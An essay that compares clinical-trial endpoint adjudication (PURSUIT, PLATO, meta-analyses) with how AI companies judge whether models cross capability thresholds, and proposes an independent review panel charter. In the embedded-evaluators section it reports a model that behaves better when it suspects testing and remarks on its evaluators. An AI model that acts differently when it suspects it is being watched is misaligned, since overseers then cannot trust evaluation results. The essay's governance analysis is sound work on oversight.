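*Disagreements between central clinical events committee and site investigator assessments* (Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues, 2001) re-examines the 983 cases. The committee alone had counted 816 of them as heart attacks. A third of these patients had a raised blood marker but no symptoms or changes on a heart tracing. Another third had had bypass surgery or a stent procedure, after which doctors often disagree about what counts as a heart attack. The hospitals alone had counted the other 167, and their most common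 mistake was to report as new the heart attack that had brought the patient into the trial.

The choice of judge made a large difference to the drug's apparent benefit.

| Who judged heart attacks | Death or heart attack, eptifibatide | Death or heart attack, placebo | Relative reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 14.2% | 15.7% | 9.6% | 0.042 |
| Hospitals | 8.1% | 10.0% | 19.0% | 0.0007 |

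Eptifibatide passes the usual test of significance either way, but by the committee's count its relative benefit is only half as large.

Later deaths help show who was right.

| Who found a new heart attack | Patients | Died within 30 days | Died between 30 days and 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9,366 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Committee only | 816 | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Hospital only | 167 | 24.0% | 2.3% |
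| Both | 599 | 22.0% | 5.7% |

When only the committee had found a heart attack, the patient was more than twice as likely to die in the later period as a patient with no heart attack, so as a group these patients had clearly suffered something serious that the hospitals had missed. The high early death rate in the "hospital only" group is partly an artefact, because some local doctors had labelled sudden deaths as heart attacks without evidence.

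The committee probably also counted some trivial events. A cardiologist later judged 98 of the extra heart attacks it had counted to be so doubtful that only some doctors would accept them. Excluding them raises the relative reduction slightly, to about 11%, and lowers the p-value to 0.021. The cardiologist did not know which drug the patients had received, but the trial's results were already public, so these judgements are weaker evidence than the original count.

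### Equal and unequal errors

Errors equally common in both arms tend to shrink a drug's apparent effect, as in the earlier HOPE example. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) examined how different ways of adjudicating can limit these errors. Errors that are more common in one arm can make a useless drug look effective.

Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each arm, and 100 in the control arm have a heart attack. The table shows what the investigators would count in four situations.

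| What the drug really does | Errors | Control arm count | Treated arm count | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents a fifth of heart attacks | None | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Prevents a fifth of heart attacks | Equal | 125 | 110 | 0.88 |
| Nothing | Equal | 125 | 125 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | Unequal | 125 | 97 | 0.78 |

With equal errors, doctors in both arms miss 20% of real heart attacks and wrongly record one in 5% of the other patients. In the control arm they count 80 real heart attacks and 45 false ones. In the treated arm of the second row they count 64 real and 46 false. The difference between the arms shrinks from 20 real heart attacks to 15 recorded ones.

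In the last row, doctors know who is taking the new drug and are slower to suspect a heart attack in those patients. Among them, the doctors miss 30% of real heart attacks and wrongly record a heart attack in only 3% of the other patients, so they record 70 real heart attacks and 27 false ones. The trial finds a statistically significant 22% reduction in heart attacks, even though the drug does nothing.

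False events pull the relative risk towards 1, whereas missing the same share of real events in each arm leaves it unchanged. If the doctors in the second row had missed 20% of heart attacks in each arm but recorded no false ones, they would have counted 80 and 64, and the relative risk would still be 0.80. This difference may explain part of PURSUIT's result, because the hospitals missed many heart attacks, while the committee found most of them but added some doubtful ones. Chance may explain some of it too.

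The example also shows why the search for events matters. Suppose a perfect committee reviews the last row's trial but receives only the events doctors reported. It removes every false one, leaving 80 heart attacks in the control arm and 70 in the treated arm. The useless drug still appears to prevent an eighth of heart attacks, because the committee never sees the ones doctors missed. A committee that searched every patient's records could find 100 in each arm.

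### Forty-seven trials compared

Most trials do not turn out like PURSUIT. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016), a Cochrane review, covers 47 trials with 275,078 patients in which both local assessors and a committee judged the same kind of event. For each trial, the reviewers divided the odds ratio for the treatment effect based on the local assessors' judgments by the one based on the committee's. A result of 1 means that both sets of judgments gave the same treatment effect, and a result below 1 means that the local assessors' judgments showed a larger benefit.

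The average was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.04. Results varied between trials no more than chance would predict, so there probably weren't many large differences in opposite directions that cancelled out in the average. But the result depended on how a trial was run.

| How the trial worked | Trials | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local assessors were blinded | 35 | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
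| Local assessors were not blinded, and someone else identified events for the committee | 2 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.12 |
| Local assessors were not blinded, and they identified events for the committee | 10 | 1.11 | 0.96 to 1.27 |

The 35 trials with blinded assessors are strong evidence that a committee rarely changes the estimated effect in such trials. The 0.76 is what one would expect if unblinded doctors exaggerate a treatment's benefit and a committee with its own source of events corrects them. But it comes from only two trials, and neither unblinded group's result differs significantly from 1. The evidence of a difference between the three groups is stronger (p = 0.03).

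In an earlier analysis, *Evaluating the benefit of event adjudication of cardiovascular outcomes*, Pogue, Walter and Yusuf (2009) studied ten heart trials with 95,038 people and more than 9,000 events. The average ratio was again 1.00, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.02, and adjudication barely changed the number of events. They found no difference between blinded and unblinded trials, but few of the trials were unblinded and a single centre had run all ten.

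Later trials mostly fit this pattern. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results* examined POINT, a blinded stroke prevention trial with 4,881 patients, and found that adjudication did not substantially change the results. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* examined a blinded cancer trial of 147 patients. Central reviewers disagreed with local ones about eight patients, and the hazard ratio moved from 0.39 to 0.40.

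Even frequent disagreement between assessors may have little effect on a trial's result. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* describes a stroke trial of three treatments in which local and central assessors gave different disability scores to about a quarter of patients. Neither set of scores showed a clear effect of any treatment. The largest change was for the drug metoclopramide, whose odds ratio moved from 0.73, which was borderline significant, to 0.84. When a result is that close to the significance threshold, adjudication could change a trial's conclusion even if it changes the estimate only modestly.

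### PLATO

PLATO is the best-known trial in which adjudication may have changed the result. It compared AstraZeneca's anticlotting drug ticagrelor with an older one, clopidogrel, in 18,624 people with heart attacks or unstable chest pain. Within a year, 9.8% of those on ticagrelor and 11.7% of those on clopidogrel had a heart attack or stroke or died of vascular causes. A committee of 51 adjudicators, who were not supposed to know which drug each patient was taking, reviewed more than 10,000 events.

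The committee's decisions widened the gap in heart attacks. Doshi's 2024 investigation for the BMJ, *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, used FDA records and gives different figures from the PLATO investigators' own analysis, *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication*.

| Heart attacks | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel |
|---|---|---|
| BMJ: hospital reports | 504 | 548 |
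| BMJ: after adjudication | 504 | 593 |
| Investigators: hospital reports | 580 | 618 |
| Investigators: after adjudication | 610 | 689 |

The committee added 45 heart attacks to the clopidogrel arm and none to the ticagrelor arm by the BMJ's count, or 71 and 30 by the investigators' count. The BMJ's final figures match the number of heart attacks that counted towards the main endpoint, while the investigators' figures include all heart attacks. The hazard ratio for heart attacks was 0.88 using the hospitals' reports (just short of statistical significance) and 0.84 using the committee's decisions (significant).

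The increase could be uneven without bias, because if ticagrelor prevents heart attacks, fewer of those that hospitals missed will be in the ticagrelor arm. With a true hazard ratio of 0.84, the expected split of 101 extra heart attacks is about 46 in the ticagrelor arm and 55 in the other. The actual split of 30 and 71 is more uneven. But these are net figures, because the committee rejected some reported heart attacks as well as adding others. If it made several hundred changes in each direction, chance could produce a gap of this size.

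Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical officer, reviewed AstraZeneca's second application in 2011 and recommended against approval. He called the application "the worst in my experience regarding completeness of the submissions" and doubted the trial's data as a whole. In the United States, patients on ticagrelor had a 27% higher risk of the main endpoint than those on clopidogrel. Outside companies monitored all the hospitals there and in three other countries, and ticagrelor did worse than clopidogrel in all four. AstraZeneca attributed the American result to higher doses of aspirin. The FDA's leaders approved the drug, as their outside advisers had recommended by seven votes to one.

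Doshi also examined 20 deaths whose cause the adjudicators could not agree on. Seventeen were in the clopidogrel arm and three in the ticagrelor arm. If each death were equally likely to be in either arm, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 400 times. That figure overstates the evidence, because anyone who searches a large dataset for odd patterns will find some. In six of the 20 cases, the final classification changed whether the death counted towards the main endpoint, and every change favoured ticagrelor. Six deaths can't account for much of a result based on 864 events in one arm and 1,014 in the other.

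Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues, including Marciniak, make the broadest criticism in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (2025). They obtained the full adjudication records after going to court. Across all kinds of event, including bleeding, disagreements between hospitals and the committee were roughly balanced between the drugs. But among the 1,878 events in the main endpoint, the committee changed the hospital's classification in 211, and 139 of those changes favoured ticagrelor while 72 favoured clopidogrel.

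Serebruany and colleagues put the odds of this happening by chance at one in 485 trillion. If each change were equally likely to favour either drug, the odds would be roughly one in 200,000, which is still very small. Other parts of the statistics are unreliable too. The estimated ratio for heart attacks, 2.31, falls outside its own confidence interval of 2.79 to 43.94. A more basic problem is that the 1,878 events are those that remained after adjudication, so the count seems to leave out events that the committee rejected. Including them could make the imbalance smaller or larger.

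If all 67 surplus changes wrongly added events to the clopidogrel arm, the correct count for that arm would be 947 events instead of 1,014. Ticagrelor's advantage would then fall from about 15% to about 9%, close to the limit of statistical significance. Adjudication could therefore have determined whether the trial succeeded, but it probably does not account for the whole difference between the drugs.

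Serebruany had brought a whistleblower lawsuit against AstraZeneca in 2012. The US Justice Department investigated, closed the case in August 2014 and later told the BMJ that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit". In a response posted under an earlier BMJ article, *US lawyers investigate trial that secured license for AstraZeneca’s antiplatelet drug* (2013), PLATO's academic leaders wrote that the closure "should remove any remaining doubts about the reliability of the trial results". They disclosed that AstraZeneca had given their institutions grants for the trial. They had also defended the trial in a journal article, *Review of the accumulated PLATO documentation supports reliable and consistent superiority* (Wallentin, Becker and colleagues, 2014).

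AstraZeneca told Doshi that it had nothing to add to its 2014 statement. The trial's two chairmen did not answer Doshi's questions, but they maintain that the BMJ article contains no new evidence, according to ChemAnalyst's *PLATO Trial Under Renewed Scrutiny 15 Years Later*. Eric Bates, a co-author of the American treatment guidelines, wants them reconsidered because later trials did not confirm ticagrelor's advantage. But he sees no reason to challenge PLATO itself, and thinks care has improved since the trial, leaving less for the drug to prevent.

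Closing a fraud investigation doesn't settle whether the adjudicators were truly blinded. Ticagrelor causes more bleeding and breathlessness than clopidogrel, so a medical record that mentioned these could have helped adjudicators guess which drug the patient took. The published figures don't prove bias or rule it out. The trial's investigators could have prevented much of the dispute by publishing how many events the committee added, rejected and reclassified in each arm. Another committee could still review a sample of the files with every mention of side effects removed.

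### When a committee is worth its cost

The case for a committee is strongest when local assessors know which treatment each patient received and the event requires judgement. Even then, the bias may be small. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* compared local and central assessors in unblinded cancer trials and found a slight bias in local judgements of when the disease had worsened, but none in judgements of whether tumours had shrunk. Only about half the trial reports that mentioned both kinds of assessment gave results for both, so the comparison may miss some of the worst cases.

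Some events leave much more room for judgement than others. In seven trials covered by *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, committees confirmed 88% to 99% of the cardiovascular deaths that local doctors reported, but only 62% to 88% of the hospital admissions for heart failure. No committee is needed to decide whether a patient has died, so a trial that combines deaths from any cause with admissions could send adjudicators only the admissions, and perhaps the causes of death.

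In a large blinded trial with a clear definition and well-trained doctors, full adjudication probably adds little except cost. The organisers could start with a random sample of files from each arm and review the rest only if disagreements were common or more frequent in one arm. A committee can still be useful if local doctors vary widely in training, as they did in ADVANCE, a diabetes trial described in *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results*. It may also help if investigators want to know how common an event is, because hospitals in the PURSUIT trial missed more than half the heart attacks that the committee counted.

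To get unbiased decisions, trialists have to standardise testing as well as adjudication, because a committee can judge only the evidence that was collected. If doctors order fewer blood tests for patients on a new drug, even blinded adjudicators will find fewer heart attacks in that group. The PURSUIT trial guarded against this by requiring blood tests for every patient, and only 26 of its 10,948 patients had no result for the main marker.

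## Who judges that a model has crossed a threshold

In clinical trials, someone other than the treating doctors often decides whether a patient had an endpoint event. AI companies still judge for themselves whether their models have crossed a capability threshold, although outsiders now read their reports, test their models and work in their offices.

### Inside the companies

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses which level a model has reached and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leaders can act without the group, so it cannot stall a decision. Leaders also appoint the group's chair and members and choose whether to renew the members' one-year terms. Members therefore depend for reappointment on the executives whose releases their findings can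 delay. The board is the main check on those executives and can reverse their decisions.

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. They need both bodies to approve the report only if a comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision. The officer also settles disputes about what the policy means, so the same person can interpret a vague word in a threshold and then apply it. As a useful safeguard, at least 200 employees receive the complete report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

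Google DeepMind discloses the least. According to its framework, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, but Google DeepMind doesn't name that body or explain how it settles disagreements. In a report on its responsibility work, Google (2026) says a Launch Review forum approves model releases, alongside an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. Google DeepMind (2025) described an AGI Safety Council that recommends safety measures and works with a Responsibility and Safety Council. Outsiders can't tell which of these four bodies, if any, decides that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level.

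At OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps at Google DeepMind too, the people with the final say on whether a model has crossed a threshold also have to bear the consequences of deciding that it has. Clinical trials separate these roles, so an adjudicator who decides that a patient had a heart attack does not have to decide whether the company may sell the drug.

### When Anthropic must ask outsiders

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review. It must obtain a full review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information readers need to judge the conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research.

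Under the rule, reviewers therefore come in only after Anthropic has made the judgment that most needs checking. If it wrongly decides that a model falls short of the threshold, the rule does not require anyone outside the company to review that decision. Insiders also judge whether the redactions are significant, although the officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each make that finding alone. GovAI complained in early 2026 that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Anthropic partly addressed the problem in April by letting the trust request a review of any report, and it has often invited reviews that its rules did not require.

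It isn't clear whether the rule applies now. The rule refers to a model that crosses the threshold, but when Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research threshold, it was describing the company's research as a whole, not its newest model. Read literally, the rule could mean that Anthropic still has no highly capable model. One could also argue that the announcement is enough, because the threshold is mostly about the pace of the company's research. Anthropic could avoid the question by having outsiders review every risk report.

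Under the conflict-of-interest rules, neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work, nor anyone above them in its hierarchy, may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

Anthropic sends the reviewers its report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Those comments may arrive more than a month after the chief executive has decided. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish the outside review before the board sees the report, which would help, but the chief executive normally decides even earlier.

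Reviewers see almost everything, since Anthropic may withhold only what it must for legal reasons. They comment on whether the evidence is sufficient, the reasoning is sound and the public redactions are justified, but they don't vote on the threshold.

### What reviewers have found

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument, which relied on a small staff survey. The survey's questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone, but that later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. Anthropic planned to revise the report.

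METR needs more than the published text to review a company's risk assessment. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also draws on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Reviewers learn much less from testing a model from outside. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did so well that the tests could not set an upper limit on its ability. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

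The terms of publication have also varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October review of how it assesses the risk of sabotage by its own models. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions.

METR's November assessment of automated research shows what access can reveal and how little of it may reach the public. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but according to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Only someone who had read both versions could have found the difference. METR thought calling the figure roughly two would have been more informative.

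Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help rival developers. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. When a House of Commons committee asked about the missing material, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide it and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

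Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The assessment may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was already close to making it. Cotra notes that the week before the announcement, the company had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Evaluators who work inside

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, including company equipment, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as evaluators.

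OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication. In an earlier post on outside testing, OpenAI said one reason to use such assessors was to protect against "self-confirmation".

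The case for embedding evaluators inside AI developers is that some dangers appear long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. When Apollo Research tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October, the model misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but it mentioned more often that it might be in a test and once greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". This made Apollo less confident in the improvement.

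Government institutes also test models. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the US AI Safety Institute, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The institutes can bring national security expertise that private testers lack, but they don't decide whether a model has crossed a company's threshold.

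| Outsiders | What they see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts consulted by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The evidence going to the group | Advise |
| Reviewers under Anthropic's policy | A nearly complete risk report | Comment |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Investigate and comment |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Investigate and comment |
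| UK and US government institutes | Models, sometimes before release | Test and advise |

None of these outsiders decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to remove to be a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

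The criticism of METR's authority is right. The criticism of its independence is harder to accept in full, because METR publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May and disagreed with the company's reading of a threshold in November. But criticising a company in a report does not show that METR would be willing to stop a release worth billions of dollars, which it has not yet been in a position to do.

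### What carries over from trials

Adjudication committees seem most useful when the local doctors know who received which treatment and identifying the event requires judgement. Executives who judge their own company's model are in much the same position, so the case for an independent panel is at least as strong here as in most trials. Nobody has compared a panel's verdicts with a company's, so it is unknown whether a panel would change many of them.

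A panel could borrow four practices from clinical trials: working from a charter, hiding facts that should not affect the verdict, voting separately, and recording dissent. The facts to hide are the model's name, developer and release date. A reviewer who knows that a launch is due soon may give too much weight to a weak argument for clearing the model.

Embedded evaluators can't be blind, because they work beside the people training the model. But they are well placed to notice a missing test or half-hearted elicitation. It is best for them to check that the evidence is complete, and for reviewers who have never worked with the model to judge that evidence. The PURSUIT trial's organisers and its committee divided the work similarly.

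Testers can also hide their prompts from the developer. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing a testing arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This prevents a company from training a model on the questions and so making the panel's evidence less reliable.

Separate votes matter because people who discuss a case first tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent and the majority decides, the panel wrongly clears it 2.8% of the time. If the three instead share a single judgment in half of cases, with the same 10% chance of error, and judge independently in the rest, the figure rises to 6.4%.

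### A sketch of a charter

1. **Scope.** The panel judges whether a model meets each condition in a named version of a threshold. The developer's leaders, or a regulator with the power to do so, decide what happens next.
2. **Members.** A body that the developer does not control appoints three reviewers for a fixed term. They have no financial interest in any AI developer, and their fee does not depend on the verdict.
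3. **Definitions.** Before they open the file, the reviewers agree in writing on what any vague words mean.
4. **The file.** It contains every planned test, including failures and abandoned tests, with the number of attempts, the tools and the hours of expert work. Embedded evaluators certify that it is complete, and a clerk removes the model's name, developer and release date.
5. **First vote.** Within ten working days, each reviewer separately records "met", "not met" or "undetermined" for every condition, with the evidence that decided it.
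6. **Further tests.** The reviewers then discuss the case and may ask for more tests, which the developer has five working days to run. They vote again, but their first votes stay on the record.
7. **Result.** A condition is met if at least two reviewers say so, and not met only if all three agree. Any other combination is undetermined. The threshold is crossed if any condition joined by "or" is met.
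8. **Safeguards.** The developer applies the threshold's safeguards while any condition is undetermined.
9. **Publication.** The panel publishes its votes and reasons within 30 days. The developer may redact evidence that would help attackers or rivals, but not the votes or the fact that it made redactions.

The seventh rule deliberately makes it harder to clear a model than to leave the question open. If each of the three reviewers has an independent 10% chance of overlooking a dangerous ability, all three will overlook it in only 1 in 1,000 cases. But if each also has an independent 10% chance of doubting a harmless model, at least one will doubt it 27% of the time, and the developer will have to keep its safeguards on until someone resolves the doubt.

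### An invented case

Suppose a developer has a cybersecurity threshold with two conditions. A model meets the exploit condition if, without human help, it develops working zero-day exploits for at least five of 20 listed hardened systems, with ten attempts at each. It meets the strategy condition if, given only a broad goal, it invents a new kind of attack and carries it out against a hardened target.

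The file shows working exploits for six systems, but for two of them a tester restarted the model after it got stuck. The model also broke into a hardened test network by a route the testers had never seen, though one of them later found something similar in an old conference talk.

The reviewers had not agreed beforehand whether a restart counts as human help. Reviewer 1 thinks it doesn't, because an attacker could restart a model automatically. Reviewer 2 thinks it does, which leaves only four exploits. Reviewer 3 wants the tests repeated. On the strategy condition, two reviewers consider the attack a variation on a known one, while Reviewer 2 isn't sure.

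| | Exploits, first vote | Exploits, second vote | Strategy, both votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Reviewer 2 | Not met | Not met | Undetermined |
| Reviewer 3 | Undetermined | Met | Not met |
| **Panel** | **Undetermined** | **Met** | **Undetermined** |

After the first vote, the safeguards stay on and the panel asks the developer to repeat the two disputed tests without restarts. The model succeeds in one of them, which brings the total to five. Reviewer 3 now votes "met". Reviewer 2 dissents because the flaw behind the fifth exploit resembles a published one that the model might have memorized.

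The panel announces that the model has crossed the threshold, that it met the exploit condition by two votes to one, and that the strategy condition remains undetermined. It also publishes Reviewer 2's reason. A company that maintains one of the listed systems would learn that it should search for flaws now, and that nobody has ruled out new kinds of attack.

If the charter had required two votes for "met" and treated every other outcome as "not met", the same evidence would have cleared the model after the first vote. The case also shows that the definition doesn't say how to treat restarts. The developer should specify this before anyone tests the next model.

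### Objections

Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a new pathogen, and many of them have worked for developers. But a panel needs only a few. If three reviewers had each spent three weeks on each of the eight verdicts compared earlier, the work would have taken 72 weeks in total, about what one full-time expert does in the 18 months those verdicts spanned. Developers also reach many less publicized verdicts that a model is below a threshold. A panel could not review them all, but it could review the close ones and a random sample of the rest. Access alone won't make up for a shortage of skill, as Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman suggested in remarks that also stress expertise and repeatable tests, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

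Secrecy is a better reason to limit what a panel publishes than to avoid having one. Details of a working exploit or a biological method could help an attacker, and training methods are valuable to competitors, but a panel can report that it voted two to one without revealing either. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers about the evidence, as they now have to trust METR, so who appoints the reviewers matters more.

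Companies may also object that a panel is too slow. The charter's deadlines add up to about three weeks, and OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets" for Astra, so a panel could have worked within that time. But OpenAI made its first decision overnight, which is too fast for a panel, so the developer must still act on its own suspicions immediately.

Blinding reviewers to the model's identity would often fail. If only one company has a model that can break into a fully updated browser, any specialist will recognise it from the results. After voting, reviewers could write down which model they think they judged, and the panel could publish how often they guess correctly. If they nearly always do, readers should not trust the verdict more because it was blinded. Hiding the release date may reduce the pressure on reviewers even when they recognise the model.

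Blinding is weaker than in clinical trials, so the independence of evaluators matters more, but it is the least convincing part of current arrangements. Companies have given METR access to their models and free tokens for using them, which they can stop providing. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

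Developers could instead pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and a separate body would use the fund to hire the reviewers. A company would then have no say over who judged its model and could not punish a reviewer by ending a contract. If it refused to provide evidence, a voluntary panel could only record the refusal as "undetermined" and publish it, but the European Commission can already demand documents and appoint its own experts.
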